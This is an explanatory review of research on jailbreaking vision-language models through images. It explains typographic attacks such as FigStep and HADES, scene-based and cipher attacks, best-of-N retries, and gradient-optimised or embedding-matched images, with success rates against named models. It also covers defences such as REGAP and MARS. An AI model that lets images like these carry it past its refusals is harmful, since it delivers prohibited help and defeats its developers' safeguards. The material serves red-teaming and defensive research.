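# Jailbreaking vision-language models through images: typographic and cross-modal attacks, and the defences against them

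## How a language model receives an image, and why safety training on text can miss it

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to ask about photographs, scanned letters, charts and screenshots. Developers use safety training to teach these models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with such a request anyway. Since 2023, researchers have shown that a VLM may answer a request it would refuse as text if part of the request is given as an image.

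There are two main families of attack. The first uses images whose content a person could recognise, such as printed words or a scene that implies what the text prompt leaves out. In a typographic jailbreak, which belongs to this family, the attacker moves the harmful request out of the prompt and into readable text in the picture. The second family uses optimised images. The attacker adjusts the pixels by gradient descent, making many small changes that each strengthen the intended effect, until the model's behaviour changes. Both families exploit the route by which an image reaches the part of the system that learned to refuse.

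### One harmless query, step by step

Suppose someone photographs a bus timetable and asks, "When does the last bus leave?" The vision encoder first cuts the photograph into small patches and turns them into embeddings, vectors of numbers that represent pieces of an image or text inside a model. In LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM used in much of this research, a picture becomes 576 such vectors. The language model has its own embedding space for words, so a connector, in LLaVA a small two-layer network, maps each image vector into that space. The language model then receives the image vectors and the question as one sequence and writes its answer piece by piece. The "23:40" printed on the timetable reaches the language model only through the image vectors, never as typed characters.

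Developers usually assemble these parts from existing models. In *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025) describe how developers train LLaVA-type models. During pretraining, developers freeze the encoder and the language model and train only the connector. They adjust its weights to minimise −log P(caption | image vectors), which raises the probability that the frozen language model assigns to the correct caption. They then train all three parts together on questions and answers about images.

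Only the language model received safety training, which was in text and came before these steps. The encoder learned to match pictures with captions and the connector learned to support captioning; neither task involves refusing anything. Newer models are trained differently, but *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) still describes VLMs as typically inheriting their safety from the language model, with little safety training on images, because unsafe image data are harder to collect than unsafe text.

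A vision-language model may inherit only part of its language model's safety training. Yang and colleagues gave 750 harmful prompts from the HADES benchmark to Vicuna-7B, the language model inside LLaVA, and a judge model marked 26.1% of the answers as unsafe. When LLaVA received the same prompts, each with a related web image, 68.3% of its answers were marked unsafe. The image may not account for the whole rise, because LLaVA's language model has had further training that Vicuna has not.

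### How CLIP learned to read

Many VLMs encode images with CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, or a related model. OpenAI trained CLIP on pictures and captions from the internet with a contrastive objective, which pulls each picture's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Captions often repeat words visible in the picture, such as those on a shop front or a book cover, so recognising printed words helps the network find the right caption, even though the objective does not explicitly require reading.

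In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found single units in CLIP that responded to a thing whether it appeared as a photograph, a drawing or a written name. One responded to spiders, to Spider-Man and to an image of the word "spider". They also found that sticking a wrong label on an object often made CLIP identify the object as whatever the label said. CLIP's top guess for one photograph of a chihuahua was the correct breed, but when the word "pizza" was printed over the picture eight times, it chose "pizza" with 83.7% confidence.

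For a more systematic test, the researchers printed words at the same eight positions on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They counted an attack as successful if the target became the model's top label. The best attacks succeeded 97% of the time while changing about 7% of the pixels. Others did much worse, such as "meow", which produced the label "Siamese cat" in 46.5% of cases. Handwritten words also worked, and OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a summary of the research, notes that the attack needs only pen and paper.

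These numbers come from a forced choice, and a classifier that must pick one label may pick the word even if its embedding also represents the dog. *Dyslexify*, a later paper by Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), supports this reading. The researchers trained simple linear classifiers on the activations at each layer of several CLIP models to identify either the object or the printed word. Information about the object built up gradually through the layers. The word became recoverable abruptly in the second half, and at the last layer the classifiers identified it with over 99% accuracy in every model. The researchers also switched off a selected set of attention heads, at most about a tenth of those in a model. Accuracy on mislabelled pictures rose by up to 22 percentage points and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than one, which shows that those heads help cause the error.

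The 2021 attacks on CLIP were precursors of the typographic jailbreak rather than early examples of it, because CLIP, used as a classifier, has no requests to refuse. Those attacks made CLIP misclassify images, whereas a typographic jailbreak depends on the VLM reading the words correctly.

### What an attack success rate measures

Researchers usually measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model answers under a given attack. The figure means little unless readers know how many attempts the attacker had and who judged the answers.

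If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For example, an attack that succeeds 20% of the time on a single attempt would have a 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, tested, among other attacks, one that encodes a request in pictorial symbols. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic released in 2025, it succeeded on 15.1% of requests with one attempt and on 40.9% with five, while the formula predicts 56% for five. Part of the shortfall probably arises because requests differ. If a model answers some of them on almost every try and others never, repetition adds little. An ASR at five attempts therefore has to be measured by running five attempts,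 and it isn't comparable with another paper's single-attempt figure.

The method of judging responses matters as much. Azulay and colleagues used the majority verdict of three language models and counted only full compliance as success. All three judges agreed in 84.3% of 3,975 runs. D'Incà and colleagues instead measure refusals, which they detect by matching stock phrases such as "I am sorry". A low attack success rate (ASR) does not imply a high refusal rate, because a model that misreads a picture neither refuses nor complies. On one of Azulay and colleagues' attacks, a set of visual riddles, Claude Haiku 4.5 misunderstood the task in 60% of cases. A low ASR that results from such misunderstandings is weak evidence of safety, and a model that reads pictures better might be easier to jailbreak.

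### Geometry: images lie where text does not

Even after the connector processes an image, image embeddings and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the language model's input space. Researchers call this the modality gap. In LLaVA, Yang and colleagues found that distances between image and text embeddings were more than 30 times as large as those among text embeddings. If refusals depend on patterns that the language model learned in the text region, an input from outside that region may not trigger a refusal.

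To test this, they scored the gap by comparing the means and covariances of the two sets of embeddings across all layers, then correlated that score with the share of unsafe answers. The correlation was 0.71 for fully trained models, and 0.78 when they measured the gap just after pretraining. Both figures come from five open models, by the paper's count, which is too few to rule out chance or some other difference between the models.

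The paper's intervention, REGAP, is more informative. It adds a penalty to the pretraining objective, the average squared distance between the image and text embeddings of the same pair, so that the connector learns to place images nearer to text. On HADES prompts with web images, LLaVA's unsafe rate fell from 68.3% to 52.0%. On FigStep, an attack that prints the request as readable text, it fell only from 59.0% to 58.8%. REGAP helped more against FigStep in another model, ShareGPT4V, where the rate fell from 46.9% to 35.1%. The gap between image and text embeddings therefore seems to contribute to unsafe answers, but partly closing it doesn't work equally well for every attack and model.

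D'Incà and colleagues studied the refusal direction in the language model's activations. This direction is the mean activation at the last input position over harmful text prompts that the model refuses, minus the same mean over harmless text prompts that it answers: d = μ(refused) − μ(accepted). Earlier research on text models had shown that suppressing this direction removes refusals.

In Google's Gemma 3, safe and unsafe images both projected strongly onto the direction, although only unsafe images would be expected to. The researchers computed a separation score, the mean cosine similarity of unsafe images with the direction minus that of safe images. The score was near zero for Gemma 3 and low for Qwen3-VL and InternVL 3.5, because a component common to all images was masking the difference. To estimate this component, the researchers fed the models randomly coloured images, which have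 visual form but no meaning, and averaged the activations. They then subtracted this average from the activation for every other image. After this re-centring, unsafe images moved towards the refused texts and safe images towards the accepted ones.

In Gemma 3, the activations for safe and unsafe images alike are shifted along the refusal direction, which complicates the simple explanation that images escape refusal by landing far from it. The models in the study still described most unsafe images without objection, and it is not obvious why such an offset should go together with so few refusals. The experiment does show that a distinction learned from text is also present in the activations for images, under an offset that one can subtract.

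The paper then uses the re-centred signal to change behaviour, with a method called MARS. If an activation, once re-centred, points towards refusal, MARS pushes it further that way in one chosen layer; otherwise it leaves the activation alone. The method needs no unsafe images and no retraining. The table shows its effect on five models captioning safe and unsafe images. It also gives their accuracy on MMMU, a general test of multimodal knowledge and reasoning, as a check on side effects.

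| Model | Unsafe images refused | Safe images refused | MMMU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% | 39.8% → 39.8% |
| Molmo2 | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% | 50.1% → 50.1% |
| InternVL 3.5 | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% | 51.3% → 51.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% | 50.8% → 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% | 50.8% → 38.2% |

Without the re-centring step, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe images and 97.1% of unsafe ones, which is strong evidence that the method needs the offset, not just the push, to tell the two apart. Qwen3.5, the newest Qwen model in the set, lost more than twelve points on MMMU, a serious drawback that gets too little attention in the paper. Captioning an unpleasant picture is also less serious than answering a harmful request, but on HADES, which pairs images with harmful instructions, Gemma 3's refusal rate rose from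 17.9% to 59.2%.

### Coverage: safety data are narrower than pretraining data

Another explanation is that safety data are much scarcer and less varied than pretraining data. In pretraining, a VLM sees a huge variety of pictures, including signs, scans and distorted lettering, and so learns to understand unusual images. It may therefore understand a harmful request in an odd-looking image but fail to refuse it, because its safety training has not generalised to such images.

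Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Why Does Weak-OOD Help?*, build this idea into a conceptual model. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, unlike the training data.) They start from the observation that mildly distorted images often jailbreak a model better than either clean or heavily distorted ones. Attack success, they write, is a product:

A = I × (1 − r) × q

Here I is the chance that enough of the harmful intent survives the distortion, r is the chance that the model refuses when it does, and q is the chance that an answer that isn't a refusal does what the attacker wanted. The equation is true by definition. The empirical claim is that mild distortion lowers r before it much reduces I and q, so success rises at first and then falls as distortion increases.

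They tested the claim on GPT-4o-mini by shuffling pieces of the images. With the mildest shuffle, the model's refusal rate dropped from 84.1% to 73.5%, while its accuracy in judging whether a request was harmful barely changed, from 38.8% to 37.6%. With the strongest shuffle, refusals fell to 63.1% and accuracy to 34.0%. The accuracy probe is weak because the scores are low even without shuffling. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 5.6% to 21.6% under mild shuffling, which suggests that the probe measures more than recognition of intent.

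Zhou and colleagues did not measure coverage, meaning how many unusual images a model's safety data contain. They call the gap between pretraining and safety training an interpretation that fits the evidence, not a demonstrated cause. Refusal might instead be more fragile because it requires finer distinctions. The closest thing to a causal test is a small fine-tuning experiment on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model. Training it on 500 harmful requests in FigStep's format, each paired with a refusal, cut FigStep's ASR from 48% to 2%. After this kind of training on printed-text images, the shuffling attack still succeeded in 30–32% of cases. The training worked mainly for the kind of image it included, as one would expect if coverage matters, but this does not prove that missing coverage caused the original weakness.

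### Timing: a weak refusal signal beside a recognised danger

Azulay and colleagues suggest that the order of processing inside the language model may also contribute. One of their attacks replaces a dangerous object in a scene with a harmless one, such as a banana, while the surroundings still imply the original object. They compared 20 of these edited pictures with the 20 originals.

The researchers used the logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into probabilities for the next word, to see what concept the model had formed. In Qwen3-VL-8B, words for the dangerous object stayed prominent in the middle-to-late layers even after a harmless object replaced it in the image, and words for the harmless object recovered only at the end. In the larger Qwen3-VL-32B, they measured how closely the activations aligned with the refusal direction. Alignment in the late layers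 was strongest for harmful text, moderate for images that showed the dangerous object, and close to the lowest baseline for the edited images. The researchers propose that the dangerous meaning emerges from context too late for the model's refusal mechanism to act on it.

They call this preliminary, and the evidence about timing is thin. The two measurements come from models of different sizes. The dangerous concept is already detectable in layers that come before or overlap with those where refusal normally peaks, so the data show that a model can recognise the concept without refusing, but not that recognition comes too late for a safety check at some earlier layer. Both measurements are also only observational, because the authors did not restore the missing refusal signal to see whether refusals came back.

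### Whether the explanations compete

All of these accounts could hold for the same model. Geometry concerns where image inputs lie, coverage concerns why safety training did not reach them, and timing concerns what happens in the layers afterwards. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) link geometry and coverage in an experiment unrelated to safety. They trained LLaVA-1.5 with an encoder that had seen only images, and removed a few everyday concepts, such as umbrellas, from the paired training data. The encoder could recognise the objects and the language model could use the words, but the combined model named the missing concepts only 21.5% of the time, compared with 87.3% with the full data. They trace the failure to a mismatch between how vision and language models arrange concepts. Because they find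 that the problem comes from the data, they expect it to persist in larger models. They did not test refusal, but if it behaves the same way, it will not carry over to images without paired examples.

The accounts suggest different remedies. Correcting the geometry should help with many kinds of image at once, whereas wider training coverage protects mainly against the kinds it includes. MARS, built from text alone, raised refusals of harmful requests about videos from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL, but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL 3.5. For printed text, training on matched examples removed nearly all of FigStep's success in one model, while narrowing the modality gap barely changed it in another. MARS also comes close to the experiment the timing account still lacks, because it strengthens the refusal signal and refusals return. D'Incà and colleagues did not test MARS on pictures where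 a harmless object stands in for a dangerous one.

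## Attacks that put readable words or a meaningful scene in the image

### FigStep: the request moves into the picture

FigStep, an early and widely used typographic jailbreak, puts the request in the image and keeps the typed prompt neutral. It also changes the request from a question to the opening of an unfinished text. For example, instead of asking "How do I keep bread fresh?", the attacker would send an image that reads "Ways to keep bread fresh" and a prompt asking the model to complete the text. The attacker needs only black-box access, which means being able to send inputs and read the answers.

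In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) tested the attack on six open VLMs with 500 questions, 50 on each of ten topics that developers' usage policies restrict. They ran the attack five times per question, judged the answers by hand and counted a question as a success if any attempt produced a prohibited answer. The average ASR was 82.5%, compared with 44.8% when the questions were typed as plain text.

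The plain-text average is high partly because three of the ten topics concern expert advice, which the models often gave when asked directly. In a version of MiniGPT4 built on Llama 2, a language model with strong safety training, typed questions succeeded 67.3% of the time on those three topics but only 5.1% on the other seven. FigStep raised the rate on those seven to 76.9%. CogVLM had the largest overall rise, from 8.2% to 87.0%, but its low starting rate is misleading because it handled text without an image poorly and often replied that the image contained no such information.

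FigStep changes both the wording and the channel, so Gong and colleagues separated the two on a subset of 50 questions.

| What the model received | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT4 | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plain question, typed | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| All of FigStep's words, typed | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| The question in a picture, with a prompt to answer it | 0% | 26% | 4% |
| FigStep's picture with no prompt | 4% | 34% | 0% |
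| FigStep's picture and prompt | 92% | 90% | 82% |

The rise from 60% to 92% on LLaVA is the paper's best evidence that the image itself matters, because the words are the same in both cases. The new wording had already raised the rate from 32% to 60%, so the picture accounts for only about half of the total gain on that model. When the picture contained a printed question and the prompt simply asked LLaVA to answer it, the model answered none of the 50 questions.

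The researchers also plotted the models' final-layer embeddings of benign and prohibited questions. In LLaVA and MiniGPT4, the two groups were separate when the questions were typed but overlapped when they were presented through FigStep, which fits the view that safety training on text does not carry over to images. In CogVLM, the groups overlapped in every format, so overlap alone cannot explain why FigStep's images jailbroke that model when typed questions did not.

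### Scenes that match the request

An image can also show what the request is about. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) began *MM-SafetyBench* with a small test on LLaVA-1.5, pairing harmful questions with either a related picture from a web search or an unrelated one. With unrelated pictures, the attack success rate was about 5.1% for questions on illegal activity and 2.3% for hate speech, and it rose sharply with related ones. They suggested, without testing this, that a related picture engages the parts of the model trained on image data without any safety training, while an unrelated one leaves the language model to determine the response.

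Their benchmark has 1,680 questions across 13 scenarios and pairs each question with three images, for 5,040 pairs in total. One image is a generated scene of the question's key phrase, one shows the phrase in print, and one combines both. The typed question refers to the image instead of stating the key phrase. On the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model, the average attack success rate was 41.0% for text alone, 45.4% with the scene, 71.5% with the printed phrase and 72.1% with both.

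As with FigStep, topics such as legal and financial advice inflate the averages. Liu and colleagues counted an answer on these topics as unsafe if it lacked a disclaimer, and LLaVA usually omitted one even without an image. Over the eight scenarios that involve plainly harmful content, the average rate of unsafe answers was about 11% for text alone, 16% with the scene and 55% with the printed phrase. In these 2023 tests, the printed phrase therefore raised the rate far more than the scene did.

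*Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduced HADES, an attack that relies more on the scene. The researchers first sent 750 harmful instructions to several models with no image, a blank image or a related harmful photograph. LLaVA-1.5's attack success rate (ASR) was 26.1% with no image, 54.1% with a blank one and 68.1% with the photograph. For Google's Gemini Pro Vision, the figures were 0%, 23.3% and 30.7%. OpenAI's GPT-4V changed little, with rates of 4.8%, 3.9% and 7.2%. A blank image has no harmful content, so the mere presence of a picture weakened refusals on some models. This fits poorly with the low rates Liu and colleagues found for unrelated pictures on LLaVA-1.5, though the two papers used different questions and judges.

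The attack has three stages. The first prints the harmful keyword in the image and replaces it in the prompt with a reference to the image. The second adds a generated scene, which a language model has revised over several rounds to make it more harmful. The third adds an optimised image, and optimising it requires access to the vision-language model's gradients.

On LLaVA-1.5, removing the keyword from the prompt lowered the ASR from 65.6% to 58.1%, probably because the model sometimes misread the print. Adding the scene raised it to 78.5%, and the optimised image raised it to 90.3%, the paper's headline result. The researchers could not run the last stage on closed models, where the first two stages reached 71.6% on Gemini Pro Vision and 15.1% on GPT-4V. Removing the keyword from Gemini's prompt raised the ASR from 34.4% to 51.3%, because Gemini read print better than LLaVA did.

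### Many attempts with varied images

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an automated attack that makes random changes to an input, sends each version to the model and stops when one produces a harmful answer. With typed prompts and 10,000 samples, it reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 89% on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also jailbroke GPT-4o through images, by randomly changing the picture instead of the text. In every modality tested, the ASR rose with the number of samples along a curve that resembled a power law over several orders of magnitude.

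Differences between requests can produce such a curve. If p, the chance of success on each attempt, were the same for every request, the unanswered share (1 − p)ᴺ would shrink exponentially. Suppose instead that the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The unanswered share is then the average of (1 − p)ᴺ over that range:

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᴺ dp = 1 / (N + 1)

This is approximately a power law. Easy requests succeed early, so later attempts go increasingly to difficult ones, and progress slows but does not stop.

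*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the measured curves follow a clean power law. Other researchers had reported that the curve turns exponential at very large N, and the paper finds this consistent with the limited size of the test sets. A finite set has a hardest request with some fixed p, and once only that request remains, the simple exponential formula applies again. Evaluators need to know the curve's shape if they fit it to a hundred samples and extend it to thousands. Whatever the shape, a low single-attempt ASR is a poor guide to how often an attacker who can automate retries will succeed.

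### The same attacks on recent models

All the scores above are out of date. Azulay and colleagues reran the older attacks on six recent models, using harmful requests from the standard HarmBench set. The table gives the ASR, counting an attack as successful if any of five attempts worked.

| Model | FigStep | Printed phrase (MM-SafetyBench) | Generated scene (MM-SafetyBench) | HADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
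| GPT-5.2 | 3.8% | 5.7% | 10.8% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.1% | 5.0% | 7.6% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.1% | 11.9% | 22.2% | 12.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.9% | 5.0% | 6.3% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 11.3% | 37.7% | 56.3% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 49.1% | 33.3% | 48.7% | 11.0% |

The generated scene now succeeds more often than the printed phrase on all six models, the reverse of the result on LLaVA-1.5. Developers may have trained their models against printed requests, or newer models may understand scenes better. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Resistance also varies by attack. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted the MM-SafetyBench images far better than either Qwen model, yet FigStep succeeded on it almost half the time.

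Chen, Dawoud and colleagues published FigStep results for five other models in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (October 2026). With one attempt per request, the ASR was at most 1% on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was 13% on Qwen3-VL-8B, 29% on Gemma 3 4B and 73% on GLM-4.1V-Thinking, a small open model that reasons before it answers.

These figures are not directly comparable with those of Azulay and colleagues, who ran FigStep on a different set of models. Chen and colleagues used 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a different set. They counted a success when one judge model scored an answer at 0.5 or more on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas Azulay and colleagues required a majority of three judges to find full compliance. The number of attempts explains only part of the contrast between the two Claude models, because FigStep succeeded on Haiku 33.0% of the time with one attempt.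 The rest could come from differences in the models, the requests or the judging.

Such differences are large for GPT-4o. Gong and colleagues, who added the model to their tests later, reported that FigStep succeeded 48% of the time, while Chen and colleagues reported 0%. But plain typed requests also succeeded more often in Gong's test, at 28% against 1.3% in Chen's. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore come from easier questions or looser judging in the earlier test, rather than from better safety training.

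A model with a low FigStep score can still be vulnerable to other image attacks. Chen and colleagues tested two variants of MML, a newer attack that encodes the printed request. The variants succeeded 81% and 83% of the time on GPT-4o and 95–96% on Gemma 3 4B, but at most 2% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The success rate of another attack, VisCo, ranged from 3% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 67% on GLM-4.1V-Thinking. In Azulay and colleagues' tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro, replacing a revealing word in a picture, such as one on a book cover, with a harmless one succeeded 48.6% of the time, nearly five times as often as FigStep.

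### Whether images are the weaker channel

If safety training covers images less well than text, the same attack should work better as an image. Azulay and colleagues tested this by building typed versions of their attacks. The table covers the symbol cipher, the replacement of a dangerous object with a harmless one, and the riddles, which make the model infer missing concepts by analogy. Each cell gives the ASR for the typed version, then the image version, again with up to five attempts.

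| Model | Cipher | Object swap | Riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% / 8.2% | 16.9% / 11.5% | 24.5% / 13.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1% / 14.5% | 19.0% / 45.6% | not tested / 6.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% / 97.5% | 58.8% / 52.0% | 67.9% / 52.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7% / 40.9% | 8.1% / 4.1% | 39.6% / 13.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9% / 87.4% | 39.0% / 41.1% | 62.3% / 38.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8% / 86.2% | 29.5% / 35.6% | 51.6% / 29.6% |

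The paper's abstract highlights the cipher result on Claude Haiku 4.5, where the image version worked almost four times as well as the text version. On the other five models, the two versions differed by less than nine points. The riddles worked better as text on every model that received both versions, while the object swap worked better as text on half the models and as an image on the other half. Azulay and colleagues attribute the riddle result to ambiguity, since the models misunderstood the pictures more often than the text. If so, the gap could close as models improve. The object swap is an imperfect comparison because a sentence and a photograph supply different context.

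In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) gave four models 1,000 prompts from SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark, both as typed text and as pictures of the same text. Typed prompts succeeded much more often than images on GPT-4o (35.6% against at most 7.7%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (46.6% against 21.6%). The difference was smaller on Mistral Large 3 (85.0% against 75.5%) and negligible on Qwen3-VL-4B (48.9% against 48.2%).

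Those prompts were already jailbreaks designed for text, which favours the typed version. Some contained strings of characters that an algorithm had optimised to act on a language model. These succeeded against GPT-4o 76.4% of the time as text but only 4.9% as images, perhaps because the exact characters matter less once an encoder has turned them into image vectors. The researchers also switched off the providers' guardrails and counted any useful information as a success, even with warnings attached, so the absolute rates are high and do not describe the products most people use.

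These tests suggest that safety training on one form of a request often fails to cover another, and that which form is weaker depends on the model and the attack. They do not support a general rule that images are the weaker channel.

### What in the image makes the difference

To find out which property of an attack image matters, Chen and colleagues first measured how often models complied without one. GPT-4o complied with 1.3% of the bare harmful requests and with none when each came with an unrelated harmless photograph. It complied with 28.4% under CS-DJ, an attack that places printed parts of the request among other pictures in a grid. Adding an arbitrary picture is therefore not enough to jailbreak GPT-4o, although a blank image had affected older models. These results do not prove that the visual channel is responsible, because CS-DJ also changes the accompanying text and breaks up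 the request. Neither control supplied the attack's words as plain text, which is the comparison that made the FigStep ablation informative.

They then varied the images while keeping the harmful request the same. In the cleanest test, they filled the grid's other tiles with scenes generated to match the request, then gave each request the scenes made for another. The swap left the number of tiles, the origin of the scenes and two measures of visual detail essentially unchanged. On Qwen3-VL-8B, it lowered the ASR by 11.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.0). This was the only effect the researchers could attribute to a single measured property, the relation between scene and request.

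Most of the swapped scenes came from a different category of harm than the request, which might have made the model more likely to refuse. When the researchers swapped scenes only within a category, the ASR still fell, by 8.9 points. It is unclear whether a matching scene encourages compliance or a mismatched harmful scene provokes refusal. Qwen refused 49.5% of requests with matching scenes, 63.6% with mismatched scenes and 43.8% with ordinary unrelated photographs, which hints at the second explanation. A test with harmless generated scenes could help decide between them, but the researchers did not run one.

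The effect was also not statistically significant on any of the other four main models. Claude's results are especially hard to interpret because Anthropic's service returned an error or an empty reply to 41.5% of the requests with matching scenes before the model could answer. Scores for closed models can therefore reflect the provider's filters as well as the model. Scores also depended on the judge model, with two judges differing by as much as 18 points on the same condition.

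Increasing the number of distinct pictures in the grid from one to nine had no detectable effect on either model tested, although the CS-DJ paper had argued that visual complexity distracts a model from safety. An incidental change in the padding around the tiles coincided with a 19-point difference on Gemma 3 4B, which was larger than the effect of matching scenes on Qwen. Published attacks differ in many such details, so comparing their overall scores does little to explain why they work.

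Legibility has a clearer effect. Balakrishnan and colleagues printed their prompts at twelve sizes. At the smallest, the attack success rate was 0.3% on GPT-4o and 15.0% on Mistral Large 3. The rates rose quickly as the text became readable, then levelled off at around 6–8% for GPT-4o and 73–75% for Mistral Large 3. Heavy blur cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate from 18.0% to 0.7%. None of their distortions raised any model's rate by more than about two points. Zhou and colleagues found that mild distortion helped attacks when they shuffled images, but this may not extend to blur, noise or rotation.

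They also used separate embedding models to measure how closely each picture matched its own text. They scaled the image embedding u and the text embedding v to length one, then computed the distance d = ‖u − v‖. Across the twelve sizes, ASR tended to be higher when the distance was smaller, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93 depending on the embedding model and the VLM. The researchers propose using the distance to predict attack success with little compute.

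A simpler explanation is that the image's distance from the text and the attack's success rate both depend on legibility, since a picture of unreadable text neither resembles the text nor conveys its instructions. The distance was a poor way to compare different kinds of prompt. On GPT-4o, the prompts with the smallest average distance never succeeded as images, while another group with a larger distance succeeded 38.4% of the time. Legibility determines whether the model can read the request, but whether it then refuses depends on the request and the model.

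## Attacks that optimise the pixels, and why they seldom transfer

An optimised image can start as an ordinary photograph or as random noise. Adjusting its pixels normally requires access to the model's weights and gradients (white-box access). Outsiders have this for open models but not for commercial ones, so the danger to commercial products depends largely on transfer, meaning whether an image built on one model also works on another.

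### Why pixels are easier to optimise than words

Suppose an attacker wants a model to answer any question about a bus timetable with "There are no buses today". Call the image x, the typed prompt q and the target answer y, which the model writes as a series of word pieces y₁, y₂ and so on. The attacker looks for the image that minimises the negative log-likelihood of the target:

L(x) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x, q)

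If the model gives the whole answer a probability of 1%, the loss L is about 4.6; at 50% it is about 0.7. Each step of gradient descent calculates how L would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, then adjusts all the pixels to lower L. In a jailbreak, the target is text that the model's safety training discourages. An attacker who adds up the loss over many prompts can look for a single image that works with all of them.

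Pixels suit this procedure because their brightness varies almost continuously, so a small step along the gradient gives another valid image. Text is harder to optimise this way because words come from a fixed list. The gradient may indicate that a vector halfway between "bus" and "train" would lower the loss, but nobody can type that vector, so a text attack has to swap whole word pieces and test the results. Images also give an attacker far more possible inputs to search. In MiniGPT-4, an image takes up as much of the language model's input as 32 word pieces. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, calculated that such an image has about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ possible combinations of pixel values, while 32 word pieces from a vocabulary of 10,000 have at most 10¹²⁸ combinations.

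*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) showed that the text attacks of the time were too weak for their failure to be good evidence of safety. The better of two attacks made Vicuna produce a chosen toxic phrase in at most 8% of cases. To find out whether the model was robust or the attacks were poor, the researchers used brute force to build test cases on GPT-2, an older model, where a successful input was known to exist. The better attack found one in 11.1% of cases, and in only 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Optimised images made all four open VLMs in the study produce the toxic text every time, but this is an easier goal than getting a useful answer to a harmful request, because any output containing the phrase counted.

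Qi and colleagues showed that one image can make a model comply with many harmful requests. They optimised a picture to make the model more likely to produce 66 hateful sentences, then paired it with 40 harmful requests of four kinds. On MiniGPT-4, compliance with requests about violence and crime, which the 66 sentences did not cover, rose from 50.1% with an unaltered photograph to as much as 87.3%. For disinformation it rose from 48.9% to 91.1%. An optimised text took about 12 times as much computation and was less effective for all four kinds of request. With the text, compliance on violence and crime was 24.0%, lower than with the unaltered photograph.

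Better text attacks have since narrowed this gap for jailbreaks. *Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2024) compared optimised images with GCG, then a leading text attack, on a version of LLaVA built on Llama 2. The best image got the model to comply with 92% of harmful requests, and GCG with 82%. The continuous input helped most where the attacker needed precise control. When the aim was to make the model output one exact sentence whatever the user asked, images succeeded up to 100% of the time and GCG 13.5%.

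### Matching an embedding instead of an answer

All these image attacks need gradients from the whole model. Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023), in *Jailbreak in Pieces*, needed only the vision encoder, which developers often take unchanged from a public release such as CLIP. Their method does not specify an answer. It takes a target embedding h and adjusts an innocent-looking image x until the encoder E gives it nearly the same embedding, by minimising the distance

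‖E(x) − h‖

The language model doesn't receive the pixels, so if the match is close, it treats the disguised image like the target. For example, if the target were a photograph of a sourdough loaf and the disguised image looked like a beach, a user who sent the beach image with the question "How do I make this?" would get a bread recipe. In an attack, the target represents something forbidden and the typed question is just as generic, so a filter that checked the question and the visible picture separately would find nothing wrong with either.

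The researchers tried four kinds of target embedding in eight categories of harm. Three came from pictures showing printed words, an object, or both. The fourth was the CLIP text encoder's embedding of the words themselves. Three people judged the answers, and the table gives the average attack success rate (ASR).

| Target | LLaVA | LLaMA-Adapter V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text embedding | 0.7% | 0.6% |
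| Picture of printed words | 84.9% | 60.4% |
| Picture of an object | 84.9% | 60.8% |
| Picture of both | 87.0% | 63.3% |

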